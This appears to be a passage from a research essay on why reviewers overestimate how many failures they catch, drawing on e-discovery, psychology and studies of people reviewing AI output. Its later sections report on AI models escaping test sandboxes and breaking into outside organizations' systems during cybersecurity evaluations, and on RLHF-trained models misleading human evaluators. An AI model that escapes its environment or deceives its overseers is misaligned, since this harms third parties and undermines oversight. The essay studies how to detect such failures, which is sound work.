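Studies of user satisfaction offer weaker evidence. Su (1994), in *The relevance of recall and precision in user evaluation*, observed 40 academic users while six professionals searched on their behalf. Users who were satisfied with the completeness of the results tended to call the search a success, but precision had no significant correlation with success. This agrees with Blair's view that people do not simply mistake precision for recall. But Su did not measure how complete the results were, so the study cannot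 show whether the users' satisfaction was justified.

TREC has much more data on estimated recall, though the estimates came from calculations rather than from anyone's impression. In one of the 2010 tasks, which again used Enron emails, eight teams received some graded examples for each of eight requests. They then had to give every document in the collection a probability of being relevant. Adding up the probabilities for a set of documents gives the number of relevant ones a team should expect in it. If the documents are in order from most to least probable, a team that stops after the first *k* of *N* can therefore estimate its recall as

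(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)

A developer whose scanner gives each AI transcript a probability of containing a failure could use the same formula. It works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, including the tiny ones given to hundreds of thousands of documents that nobody will read.

The teams submitted 20 sets of probabilities. In the figures that Cormack and colleagues published, estimated recall for the top 50,000 documents was off by an average of 19 percentage points. Thirteen of the estimates were too high and seven were too low, and the average estimate was about 5 points too high. At the other three cutoffs in the published tables, between 13 and 15 of the 20 were too high. This is weak evidence of a tendency to overestimate, because teams often made several submissions that erred in the same direction.

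Some individual errors were very large. For the top 20,000 documents, one submission from the Democritus University of Thrace estimated 87 percent recall, but measured recall was 30 percent. The university submitted the same ranking with two other sets of probabilities, which gave estimates of 43 and 70 percent. A team from two law firms underestimated its recall, putting it at 8 percent when it was 42 percent. One submission from Xerox's European research center was much more accurate, with estimates within 5 percentage points of measured recall at all four cutoffs.

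The 2011 track repeated the exercise with three new requests. According to NIST's *Proceedings* (2011), teams could ask the Topic Authority to judge up to 1,000 documents per request, and some added their own manual review. Two companies, Recommind and OpenText, misestimated their recall in opposite directions. The table gives their estimated and measured recall for the top 50,000 documents, from NIST's *Legal Track results* for each company.

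| Request | Recommind's estimate | Recommind's measured recall | OpenText's estimate | OpenText's measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 401 | 51% | 66% | 73% | 42% |
| 402 | 36% | 88% | 87% | 62% |
| 403 | 19% | 99% | 88% | 67% |

Recommind found nearly all the relevant documents for request 403 but calculated that it had found less than a fifth, because it estimated that the collection contained 8,112 of them. NIST's estimate was 1,239. By contrast, OpenText overestimated its recall on request 401, where it estimated 4,452 relevant documents and NIST estimated 20,017. A second OpenText submission, which NIST scored separately, also overestimated recall on all three requests at this cutoff.

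The direction of the error could change with the cutoff. In its first submission, OpenText estimated 29 percent recall for the top 5,000 documents on request 403, but measured recall was 57 percent. Recommind reported 500 hours of document review and OpenText reported none for that submission, but two companies are too few to show that reading more documents leads to more modest estimates.

Teams also disagreed widely about how many relevant documents there were to find. For request 402, NIST recorded that the University of Melbourne estimated 262 and the company TCDI estimated 290,757. NIST's own estimate was 3,012.

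The track's organizers saw this as a practical problem. In 2010, Cormack and colleagues concluded that most systems were poor at helping users decide when to stop. A year later the organizers, in a passage that e-Discovery Team quotes, reported that several teams had reached recall about as high as anyone could reasonably measure. But they still saw plenty of room to improve the tools for estimating recall during a review, which lawyers need to justify deciding that "enough is enough".

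## Why reviewers' confidence runs ahead of what they find

The TREC teams calculated their recall, and some overestimated it while others underestimated it. People who judge their recall by impression have mostly overestimated it, like the lawyers in the STAIRS study and the searchers in Dostert and Kelly's experiment. Some explanations for this concern why reviewers expect to have found a lot, and others concern why they find less than usual. Finding less makes reviewers overconfident only if they don't lower their estimates to match.

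### Finds are visible and misses are not

In a 1960 paper on searching text by computer, Don Swanson described the "fallacy of abundance", a mistake scientists can make when looking things up in a library. In a passage that Blair quotes, Swanson wrote that finding so much on any subject "creates an illusion that little remains hidden". The scientist leaves with a satisfying pile of articles and can't tell how many others there were, or how valuable they would have been.

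Blair adds that almost any reasonable query on a large system will find something relevant, whether recall is high or low.

The lawyers in the STAIRS study knew the case well but didn't realize how many relevant documents they were missing. Blair and Maron attribute this to people being much better at recognizing something than at recalling it. The lawyers' knowledge helped them judge the documents in front of them but was little help in working out which ones were absent.

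Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) point out in *Facts vs. Fears*, a chapter on how people judge risk, that drivers who speed and tailgate make trip after trip without an accident, and that each safe trip seems to confirm their skill. Similarly, reviewers who overlook a failure in an AI system don't find out at the time, and may not for months if the failure is rare.

### A short list looks complete

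Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published the best-known experiment on omissions in 1978. They asked college students to imagine 100 occasions on which a car would not start, and to divide them among the causes on a diagram called a fault tree. One group saw six named causes and a category for all other problems. Two other groups saw only three named causes and the same "other" category. The instructions warned everyone that the named causes probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

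Students with a short list should have put the missing causes under "other". Slovic and colleagues give the average answers:

| Cause | Full list (93 students) | Short list A (29 students) | Short list B (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | 34.3% |
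| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| "Other" if students had allowed for the missing causes | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Students who saw the full list attributed 39 percent of failures to the three causes missing from list A. Students who saw list A added only about 6 points to "other" and spread the rest over the listed causes. In a second study, people who saw a short list also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely.

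Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did the same task. Those with list A put 21.5 percent under "other", but the answers of mechanics with the full list implied that it should have been 44.1 percent. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing share into "other", compared with 16 percent for students who saw the same list. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same bias, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

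The usual explanation is availability, the habit of judging something likely if examples come easily to mind. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested this against other explanations and concluded that availability is a broad threat to such estimates. Ambiguous categories made the problem worse. Someone who thinks of a corroded cable might put it under "battery" on one list and "starting system" on another, which may account for part of the shift in estimates. The experiment shows that people's estimates depend on which list they see, but without repair records to compare them with, it can't show which estimates are most accurate.

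A guide for scoring AI transcripts is a list of this kind. Adding an "other" category, as CAISI did, gives reviewers a place to record unfamiliar failures. But reviewers may still expect too few of them, as the students and mechanics did even though their list had an "other" category.

### Rare targets and second targets

In visual search tasks, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005, and it is now called the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite experiments in which miss rates rose from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent purely because targets became less common. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible,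 and drivers are more likely to miss a road hazard when hazards are rare.

Many real searches involve very rare targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women for breast cancer screening in North America. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners, though rarity may not be the only cause.

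People who miss rare targets mostly have not become worse at telling targets from other things. They demand more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, separates the two with a sensitivity *d′* and a criterion *c*, which is higher for more cautious observers:

miss rate = Φ(*c* − *d′*/2)

false alarm rate = Φ(−*c* − *d′*/2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An observer with a *d′* of 2.56 and a *c* of 0 misses 10 percent of targets and raises false alarms on 10 percent of the other items. If *c* rises to 0.76, misses rise to 30 percent and false alarms fall to 2 percent. When one item in a hundred is a target, the share of items that the observer labels correctly rises from 90 to about 98 percent, even though the observer misses three times as many targets.

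Rare failures make reviewers overconfident when they base their expectations on easier conditions. Suppose reviewers practice on transcripts, half of which contain failures, and catch 90 percent of the failures. If they expect to catch the same share in real transcripts, where perhaps one in 500 contains a failure, they will probably overestimate how many they catch.

But the effect may be weaker for reviewers who never learn whether they were right. In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, people became more cautious about rare targets only when they got feedback on their answers. In one, feedback made both novices and experts more cautious about identifying abnormal blood cells when those cells were rare, and without feedback neither group changed significantly. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead began to count more things as targets. Reviewers of AI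 transcripts often get little feedback, so they may not miss rare failures at the rates found in laboratories.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. A reviewer whose attention drifts for a page will probably still count that page as read.

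Finding one target can also make people more likely to miss another. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search". Researchers test for it by comparing how often radiologists find an abnormality when it is alone in an image and when the image contains another one. Some psychologists prefer the term "subsequent search misses", because people often keep looking after the first find and still miss the second. A reviewer who finds that an AI agent cheated on a test might similarly flag the transcript, count it as a success and move on, without noticing that the agent also deleted a file it had no permission to touch.

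### Checking with the same ideas

Reviewers who doubt their results can look again, but they tend to rely on the same ideas as the first time, so the second look may do little more than confirm what they already think. Blair, following the philosopher Karl Popper, argues that confirmation is easy to get and means little unless the test had a real chance of failing. A second query worded much like the first is unlikely to find the documents that the first one missed.

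A second reviewer helps less than expected if both reviewers have the same blind spot. Suppose a system has 100 failures and two reviewers each find 60. If their finds are independent, the second reviewer adds 24 new failures (60 percent of the 40 that the first one missed), and together they find 84. Now suppose neither reviewer can recognize 30 of the failures, and each independently finds 60 of the other 70. The second reviewer then adds only about 9 new failures, and together they find about 69. The pair with the blind spot finds fewer failures in total, but its second review looks more reassuring because it turns up so few new ones.

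Engineers call a similar problem common-mode failure. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core because their control cables ran close together. Three AI models that read transcripts with the same scoring guide may likewise be less independent than they seem, since none of them is instructed to look for what the guide leaves out.

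Experts in a field may also share assumptions. In a 1976 exercise that Slovic and colleagues describe, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay under it gave way. Each also gave a range they thought had a 50 percent chance of containing the true height, and none of the seven ranges did. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, all seven ranges would miss only once in 128 times (0.5⁷). They may have been badly calibrated, but they were also predicting the same embankment and had probably learned much the same theory, so one wrong assumption could have misled several of them.

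### When discovery slows down

Most reviewers find many failures at first and fewer as they go on. Discovery can slow down because reviewers have run out of easy failures, even though many hard ones remain. Stopping when new failures become rare seems natural and is sometimes sensible. Even Blair and Maron planned to stop looking for missed documents at the point of diminishing returns if they had not found a significant number by then.

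Imagine an AI system with 200 failures. Reviewers have a 30 percent chance per hour of finding each of 100 easy ones, and a 0.5 percent chance per hour of finding each of 100 hard ones. The number they can expect to find in hour *t* is

100 × 0.3 × 0.7ᵗ⁻¹ + 100 × 0.005 × 0.995ᵗ⁻¹

| Hour | Easy failures found that hour | Hard failures found that hour | Total found so far | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
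| 1 | 30.0 | 0.5 | 30.5 | 15% |
| 2 | 21.0 | 0.5 | 52.0 | 26% |
| 5 | 7.2 | 0.5 | 85.7 | 43% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 102.1 | 51% |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 109.5 | 55% |

The reviewers find about 30 failures in the first hour and fewer than two in the tenth. By then they have found 97 of the easy failures and 5 of the hard ones, so about half of all the failures remain undetected.

Careful reviewers might project the decline forward. Their finds have fallen by roughly 30 percent an hour, and if that continued, they would find only about four more failures, however long they searched. They would conclude that they had found 96 percent of the total, when the true figure is 51 percent. They could not clearly see the mistake from their record of finds, because without the 100 hard failures the tenth hour would produce about 1.2 finds on average instead of 1.7, and nobody could notice that difference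 in a single review. Finding 90 percent of the failures would take about 320 hours.

The example is extreme because it has only two levels of difficulty, very far apart. If all 200 failures were equally hard to find, a falling rate of discovery would be good evidence that few were left, but reviewers usually don't know how much the failures vary in difficulty.

Software companies face the same ambiguity when they inspect code. *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections* (El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich, 1999) describes companies that compare the number of defects found in each inspection with past norms. These companies take an unusually high number as a sign of bad code and an unusually low one as a sign of a bad inspection. But a low number could also mean the code is good, and a careless inspection of very bad code could produce an average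 number.

### Who gains from a reassuring result

Reviewers and their employers often prefer to hear that a review was thorough. Blair recalls enormous pressure to show that IBM's STAIRS search system worked, since the company using it had other large lawsuits pending and IBM was trying to win customers for a fairly new product. Bad search could also be very expensive. Blair mentions a utility that had to shut down four nuclear reactors, at a cost of $2 million a day, because its document system couldn't find safety manuals quickly and reliably.

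Blair also imagines a researcher who tests a search product for the company that sells it and could lose the job if the result is bad. Measuring recall involves many judgment calls, such as what counts as relevant and how long to look for missed documents. Blair thinks the pressure to get a good result can bias these choices even if the researcher means to be objective. An AI company's staff are in a similar position when they review a model the company wants to release.

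El Emam and colleagues make the same point about programmers who are behind schedule and could pass a document sooner by exaggerating how much they found. They add that objective methods are also open to pressure, because someone has to choose the inputs. Incentives can also push the other way, as when a contractor who sells further rounds of testing gains if the client believes many failures remain.

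Blair's evidence about incentives comes from experience and reasoning, since the study did not compare evaluators with different interests. Incentives also can't explain all overconfidence. Slovic and colleagues describe experiments in which people answered questions and gave the odds that each answer was right. In one, about causes of death, answers given odds of 100 to 1 were right only 73 percent of the time. In follow-up studies, the researchers offered people a bet that would win money if their odds were accurate and lose money if they were overconfident. Even with money at stake, most were eager to play, and they lost sizable sums, which the researchers later returned.

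### Inspectors who judged themselves well

The strongest evidence against a general tendency to overestimate comes from software inspection. El Emam and colleagues had 30 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany look for defects in code, each working alone with a checklist of 27 questions. Each developer read one of three pieces of code from real systems, between 375 and 666 lines long. An experienced developer had added defects to the code beforehand. Afterward, the developers estimated what percentage of the defects they had found.

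The researchers turned each estimate into an implied total. A developer who found 6 defects and claimed to have found 60 percent was in effect saying that there were 10. They then compared this with the 8 to 11 known defects in the code:

relative error = (implied total − known total) / known total

If *E* is the share of defects that a developer found and *Ê* is the share they claimed to have found, the error is *E*/*Ê* − 1. It is negative when developers overestimate their recall and positive when they underestimate it.

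The median error was zero, so the developers showed no bias as a group, but individual estimates could be well off. The middle half of the errors lay between −0.25 and +0.21. A developer at the lower end of that range who claimed to have found 60 percent had found 45 percent, and one at the upper end who claimed 60 percent had found about 73 percent. A quarter of the developers were further off in each direction. Those with more experience of the programming language or the type of software did not give significantly more accurate estimates.

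In a 1985 study cited by El Emam and colleagues, Richard Selby also found that people who looked for faults in programs had some idea of how well they had done. The correlation between their estimated and actual detection rates was 0.57 overall and 0.79 for those who read the code instead of running tests on it. People who did better therefore tended to give higher estimates, but the estimates may still have been inaccurate, because the correlation would be just as high if everyone had overestimated by 20 percentage points.

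Several things could explain why the Bosch developers did better than the lawyers. Their material was short enough to read in full, and they probably had a sense of how many defects such code usually contains. They may also have known roughly how well inspections work in general. A literature review that El Emam and colleagues cite found that inspections catch 57 percent of defects on average. If the developers all guessed something close to that, their median error could have been near zero even if they knew little about their own performance. They were also doing a training exercise, with no deadline to meet by passing the code.

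The result also depends on the list of known defects being complete. Developers sometimes reported real defects that nobody had added on purpose, and the researchers put those on the list. Any defect that all the developers missed would still be missing from it. If code had 10 known defects and 2 more that nobody found, a developer who found 6 and claimed 60 percent would actually have found 50 percent, but the researchers would score that overestimate as exactly right.

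Some people underestimate themselves. One Bosch developer, who normally wrote software for a different platform, gave a very low estimate that was far below their real detection rate. El Emam and colleagues suggest that unfamiliarity made this person cautious. They also considered whether inspectors might find the planted defects suspiciously easy and assume harder ones remained, but saw no sign of this in their data. Moore and Healy's work gives a more general reason to expect some underestimates, because people tend to underrate their performance on easy tasks. Other people's results probably matter too. El Emam and colleagues expect inspectors to lower their estimates if they learn that a colleague found many defects they had missed, and to raise them if the colleague found few. They could not test this because they kept the developers apart until everyone had given an estimate.

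## How many errors people catch when they review AI output

The Bosch developers inspected code that people had written. Several recent experiments have tested how well people find errors in AI systems' work, using outputs the researchers already knew to be right or wrong. In most of these experiments, reviewers missed about half the errors.

### Experts checking an AI judge

EduPanel is an AI system that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing, and gives reasons for each rating. Its developers tested whether experts would notice when its ratings were wrong (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026, *EduPanel*).

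Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos on ten qualities without seeing the AI's ratings. They then saw the AI's ratings and reasons, scored their agreement with each rating from 1 to 5, and could revise their own. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's ratings with wrong ones that were at least two points away from the original. They told the participants that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors.

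The experts caught 44 percent of the 26 planted errors, counting an agreement score of 1 or 2 as a catch. They also gave a 1 or 2 to 10 percent of the AI's correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, 55 percent of those that were four points off compared with 29 percent of those that were two points off. A score of 3, the middle of the scale, counted as a miss, so some experts who were counted as missing an error may still have doubted the AI's rating.

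Experts who recognized a planted error often didn't change their own rating. They revised 21 percent of their ratings where the AI's rating was a planted error, and 17 percent where it was correct. Much of this is probably because they rated the videos before seeing the AI's ratings. An expert who had given a video's pacing a 4, and then saw the AI give it a 1, could reject the AI's rating and keep the 4. Experts who missed an error could also keep their first rating, so the error didn't necessarily affect it. Reviewers who see only the AI's answer have no earlier judgment of their own to keep.

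Errors that require specialist knowledge to spot may be harder to catch than the planted ones, which the researchers chose to be verifiable from the video. One video on cell division placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. EduPanel detected the error, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge it.

### Programmers checking AI-written code

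In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) had 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, judge assertions written by AI models. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false, so programmers can use it to test whether a function gives the right results. The participants recognized 49 percent of the wrong assertions and rejected 26 percent of the correct ones.

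Someone who judged the assertions by tossing a coin would also catch half of the wrong ones, but would reject half of the correct ones too. A catch rate therefore means little without a false-alarm rate. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (*d′*) works out to about 0.6 for the programmers and 1.1 for the EduPanel experts, even though the programmers' catch rate was slightly higher. The tasks are too different for these figures to show which group was more skilled.

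The largest gap was for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The wrong assertion looks plausible but fails if the first list contains a shared element twice. Only 10 percent of the programmers who saw it recognized it was wrong, while 92 percent of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it.

The programmers' average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether they were right or wrong. Plain-English comments explaining some of the assertions did not improve accuracy overall. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions made programmers more confident than no comment did (4.25 compared with 3.99), but programmers were less accurate with them than with exact comments.

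In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 programmers who were responsible for an AI coding agent's finished work. The agent sometimes produced code that passed the supplied checks but broke one of the task's requirements (a "silent defect"). Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 percent. In 34 of the other 43 tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

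Most of them had done some checking of their own:

| How far participants got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Started with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did more than run the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. In one task, the program should have subtracted refunds from a customer's bill, but the agent's code ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases across all the tasks, participants produced evidence of a defect but didn't realize what it meant.

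After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then fixed 51 percent of silent defects, up from 28 percent, but their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. They were better at judging how thoroughly they had checked, rating their thoroughness 4.14 out of 5 when they caught a defect and 3.49 when they missed one. Asking reviewers what they did may therefore be more informative than asking how sure they are.

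The 39 percent average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8 to 75 percent. Self-described beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though these groups had only six and seven people. Kaufman and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between experience and accuracy.

### Reviewing an agent's work log

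Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested whether a better display would help people review an AI agent that answers questions by browsing the web. Twelve employees of a large technology company each reviewed eight finished tasks, half of which had wrong answers. They used a standard log for four tasks and, for the other four, a new display that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each.

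Judging from the published figures, reviewers caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. They rejected two of 24 correct answers with the standard log and none with the new display. The new display helped them find errors faster, but it also raised their average confidence when they missed one, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. The size of this increase is very uncertain because the study had so few people. The 3.6 for the standard log is slightly below the middle of the scale, which is an exception to the pattern in the programming studies.

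In an earlier round, the researchers tried three other ways of summarizing the log. Participants caught 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 percent with a checklist of requirements, but the tasks differed between types of summary. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

*HANSEL* (2026) describes another tool for checking web agents. The tool picks out evidence for the agent's answer. When the agent was wrong, people submitted the right answer in 68 percent of trials with the tool and 61 percent without it. This measure is stricter than the share of errors caught, since a reviewer could reject the agent's answer and still fail to find the right one.

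AI systems can also look for errors. In 2024, OpenAI researchers published *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, about models that write critiques of code to help people find mistakes. OpenAI has since built an AI reviewer that checks every proposed change to the company's code. It reports that the reviewer's recall and precision both improved when the reviewer could search the whole codebase and run programs. Trębacz, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, reports in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that 80 percent of developers' reactions to the reviewer were positive, and warns that developers may rely on it too much. These reactions are weak evidence of its recall, because developers can only react to the problems it reports.

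### Why wrong AI output can look right

Reviewers who don't have time to check everything look for signs of trouble, such as an argument that contradicts itself or code that fails a simple test. Language models can produce wrong answers that show none of these signs. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface features and judged wrong but well-written answers to be credible. Fluent prose, clear structure and plausible-looking citations helped to hide errors.

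Training can make this worse. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people approve of, or that a second model predicts they would approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared how people judged a model's answers before and after such training. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had answered a question about a long passage correctly. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to test a program. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made people much likelier to accept their wrong answers:

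| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, rewards based on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, rewards based on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators tried at least as hard after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after the training, and they spent slightly longer checking the trained model's programs.

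Wen and colleagues found that training removed many of the usual signs of a wrong answer. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while some from the trained model passed all of the evaluator's three to five tests. The trained model's code was also harder to read, which led evaluators to rely on those tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator tried but only 27 percent of the benchmark's tests.

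Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that flaws in the training setup may have caused much of this effect. In the reading task, the original researchers cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the training examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model that scored the answers was not given the passage, so it could reward persuasive arguments but could not check whether they were true. In the programming task, a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to follow.

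Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading setups with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and they did not see the warning sign they were looking for, rewards rising while accuracy fell. It did not appear with shortened passages and the newer model either, so shortening the passages cannot fully explain the earlier problem. They did not repeat the test with human evaluators.

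Their criticism makes it doubtful that ordinary RLHF misleads people as much as Wen and colleagues reported. But the evaluators still accepted more wrong answers when those answers were more coherent and passed simple tests, whatever had made them that way.

AI-written code can also lack a human author who can explain it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which analyzes what programmers write about code review, reports complaints that such code comes with no rationale and nobody to ask for one. These are impressions rather than measured error rates. None of the experiments above gave reviewers comparable human work, so they do not establish that people miss more errors in AI output. El Emam and colleagues cite an average catch rate of 57 percent for inspections of ordinary software, which is not much higher than the rates for AI output.

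### How many studies measured overestimation

Five of the experiments provide a catch rate and enough detail to compare their methods:

| Study | Reviewers | Errors caught | False alarms | Confidence recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 12 teaching experts | 44% | 10% | No |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 86 programmers | 49% | 26% | Yes, from 0 to 5 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | 39% (found and fixed) | Not given | Yes, from 1 to 5 |
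| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 technology workers | 54% | 8% with the standard log, 0% with the new display | Yes, from 1 to 7 |
| Wen and colleagues | 35 readers and 10 students | 53–70% before training, 30–52% after | Not given | Yes, in steps of 25 percentage points |

The EduPanel study measured only misses and false alarms, while the other four recorded reviewers' confidence in individual judgments. None of the five had reviewers estimate what share of the errors they had caught, so none measured whether reviewers overestimated their recall, as the lawyers in the STAIRS study did.

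Reviewers' confidence in individual judgments can still suggest how many errors they think remain. Someone who accepts ten outputs and is 80 percent sure of each should expect two to be wrong. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, average confidence was about 4 out of 5. If a 4 meant 80 percent sure, participants expected about 14 of their 71 solutions to be faulty, when 43 were. But nobody told them what a 4 meant, so the study is good evidence that they were overconfident but doesn't show by how much. The same is true of the study by Kaufman and colleagues, whose programmers were about as confident when wrong as when right.

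Wen and colleagues did record confidence as percentages, but their pay scheme discouraged evaluators from answering 50 percent, and they warn against treating the answers as true probabilities. On the reading task, evaluators accepted more wrong answers with 100 percent confidence after the model was trained. On the programming task, the increase was mainly in wrong programs accepted with 75 percent confidence. Wen and colleagues suspect that the student evaluators knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

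Errors were also much more common in these experiments than in many real reviews. For example, half of the answers in the agent-log study were wrong. The low-prevalence effect could lower catch rates when errors are rare.

Some studies of everyday AI use measure how confident people are in their judgments of AI output, but not how accurate those judgments are. In *Beyond Correctness* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026), 145 first-year software engineering students kept journals of their work with AI tools. They judged 82 percent of 962 outputs to be perfect and recorded their confidence in each judgment, but nobody independently checked whether the outputs were correct.

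## What real incidents revealed about AI companies' own reviews

AI companies have no answer key when they review their own models, unlike the researchers who ran those experiments. They usually learn that they missed a failure only when something other than the review reveals it, as happened several times in the summer of 2026.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, regularly tests how well they can hack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for instance, a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a secret piece of information. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company then searched its own test records for similar incidents.

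### The incident that the first search missed

On July 23, Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the real systems of an outside organization. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left a connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the exercises, had noticed, although the earliest incidents dated from April. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published its findings on July 30 hadn't noticed either.

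In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set that its July search had missed. Claude had been able to reach the internet in these runs too. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system. Anthropic disclosed the incident in September and explained that it had relied on an AI agent for the July search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to publish quickly.

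In the fourth incident, the model reached the internet by the same route as in one of the first three, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. The search missed it because its transcript was not among the 141,006 transcripts searched.

The July search therefore had a recall of at most 75 percent, or three of four incidents. Counted by test runs, it found six of seven, or 86 percent, because one incident involved four runs. Anthropic did not estimate in July how many incidents its search might have missed, so nobody can show that it overestimated its recall the way the lawyers in the STAIRS study did. But readers of the July post could easily have assumed that the 141,006 runs were all the runs in which Claude might have reached the internet.

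### A wider search in two stages

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. These included all the transcripts from the team that runs its hacking tests, records of model training, and many tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

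Recall is again the product of the shares of incidents kept at each stage, multiplied here by the share whose transcripts were in the pile at all. If the pile includes 90 percent of incidents and each of the two stages keeps 90 percent of those that reach it, recall is only 73 percent. The July search missed an incident because its transcript was not in the pile. A much larger pile makes that less likely, but it also made the automatic first stage necessary, and that stage excluded about 472 million transcripts from further review. If one in 100 million of those contained an incident, the search would have missed about five, more than it found.

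### What finding four out of four can show

The four known incidents offer a small test of the wider search. Suppose that the search has a recall of *r* and that its chance of finding one incident doesn't depend on whether it finds another. The chance of finding all four is then *r*⁴. This falls to 5 percent when

*r* = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47

If the search's recall were below 47 percent, it would have had less than a 5 percent chance of finding all four incidents. Anthropic can therefore be 95 percent confident only that recall is above 47 percent. To show with the same confidence that recall is above 90 percent, a search would have to find 29 out of 29 known incidents. Counting the seven test runs separately would raise the bound from 47 to 65 percent if the search found them all. But four of those runs were attacks on the same target in the same exercise, so a search that found one would probably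 find the others.

The lack of new incidents is also evidence. If more incidents existed and were as easy to find as the known ones, the search would probably have found some of them:

| True recall | Chance of finding all four known incidents | Chance of missing one more incident | Chance of missing all of three more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 70% | 34% |
| 47% | 5% | 53% | 15% |
| 70% | 24% | 30% | 3% |
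| 90% | 66% | 10% | 0.1% |

If there had been five more incidents, the search would have had only about a 4 percent chance of missing them all, even with a recall of 47 percent. This is good evidence that there are not many undiscovered incidents like the four.

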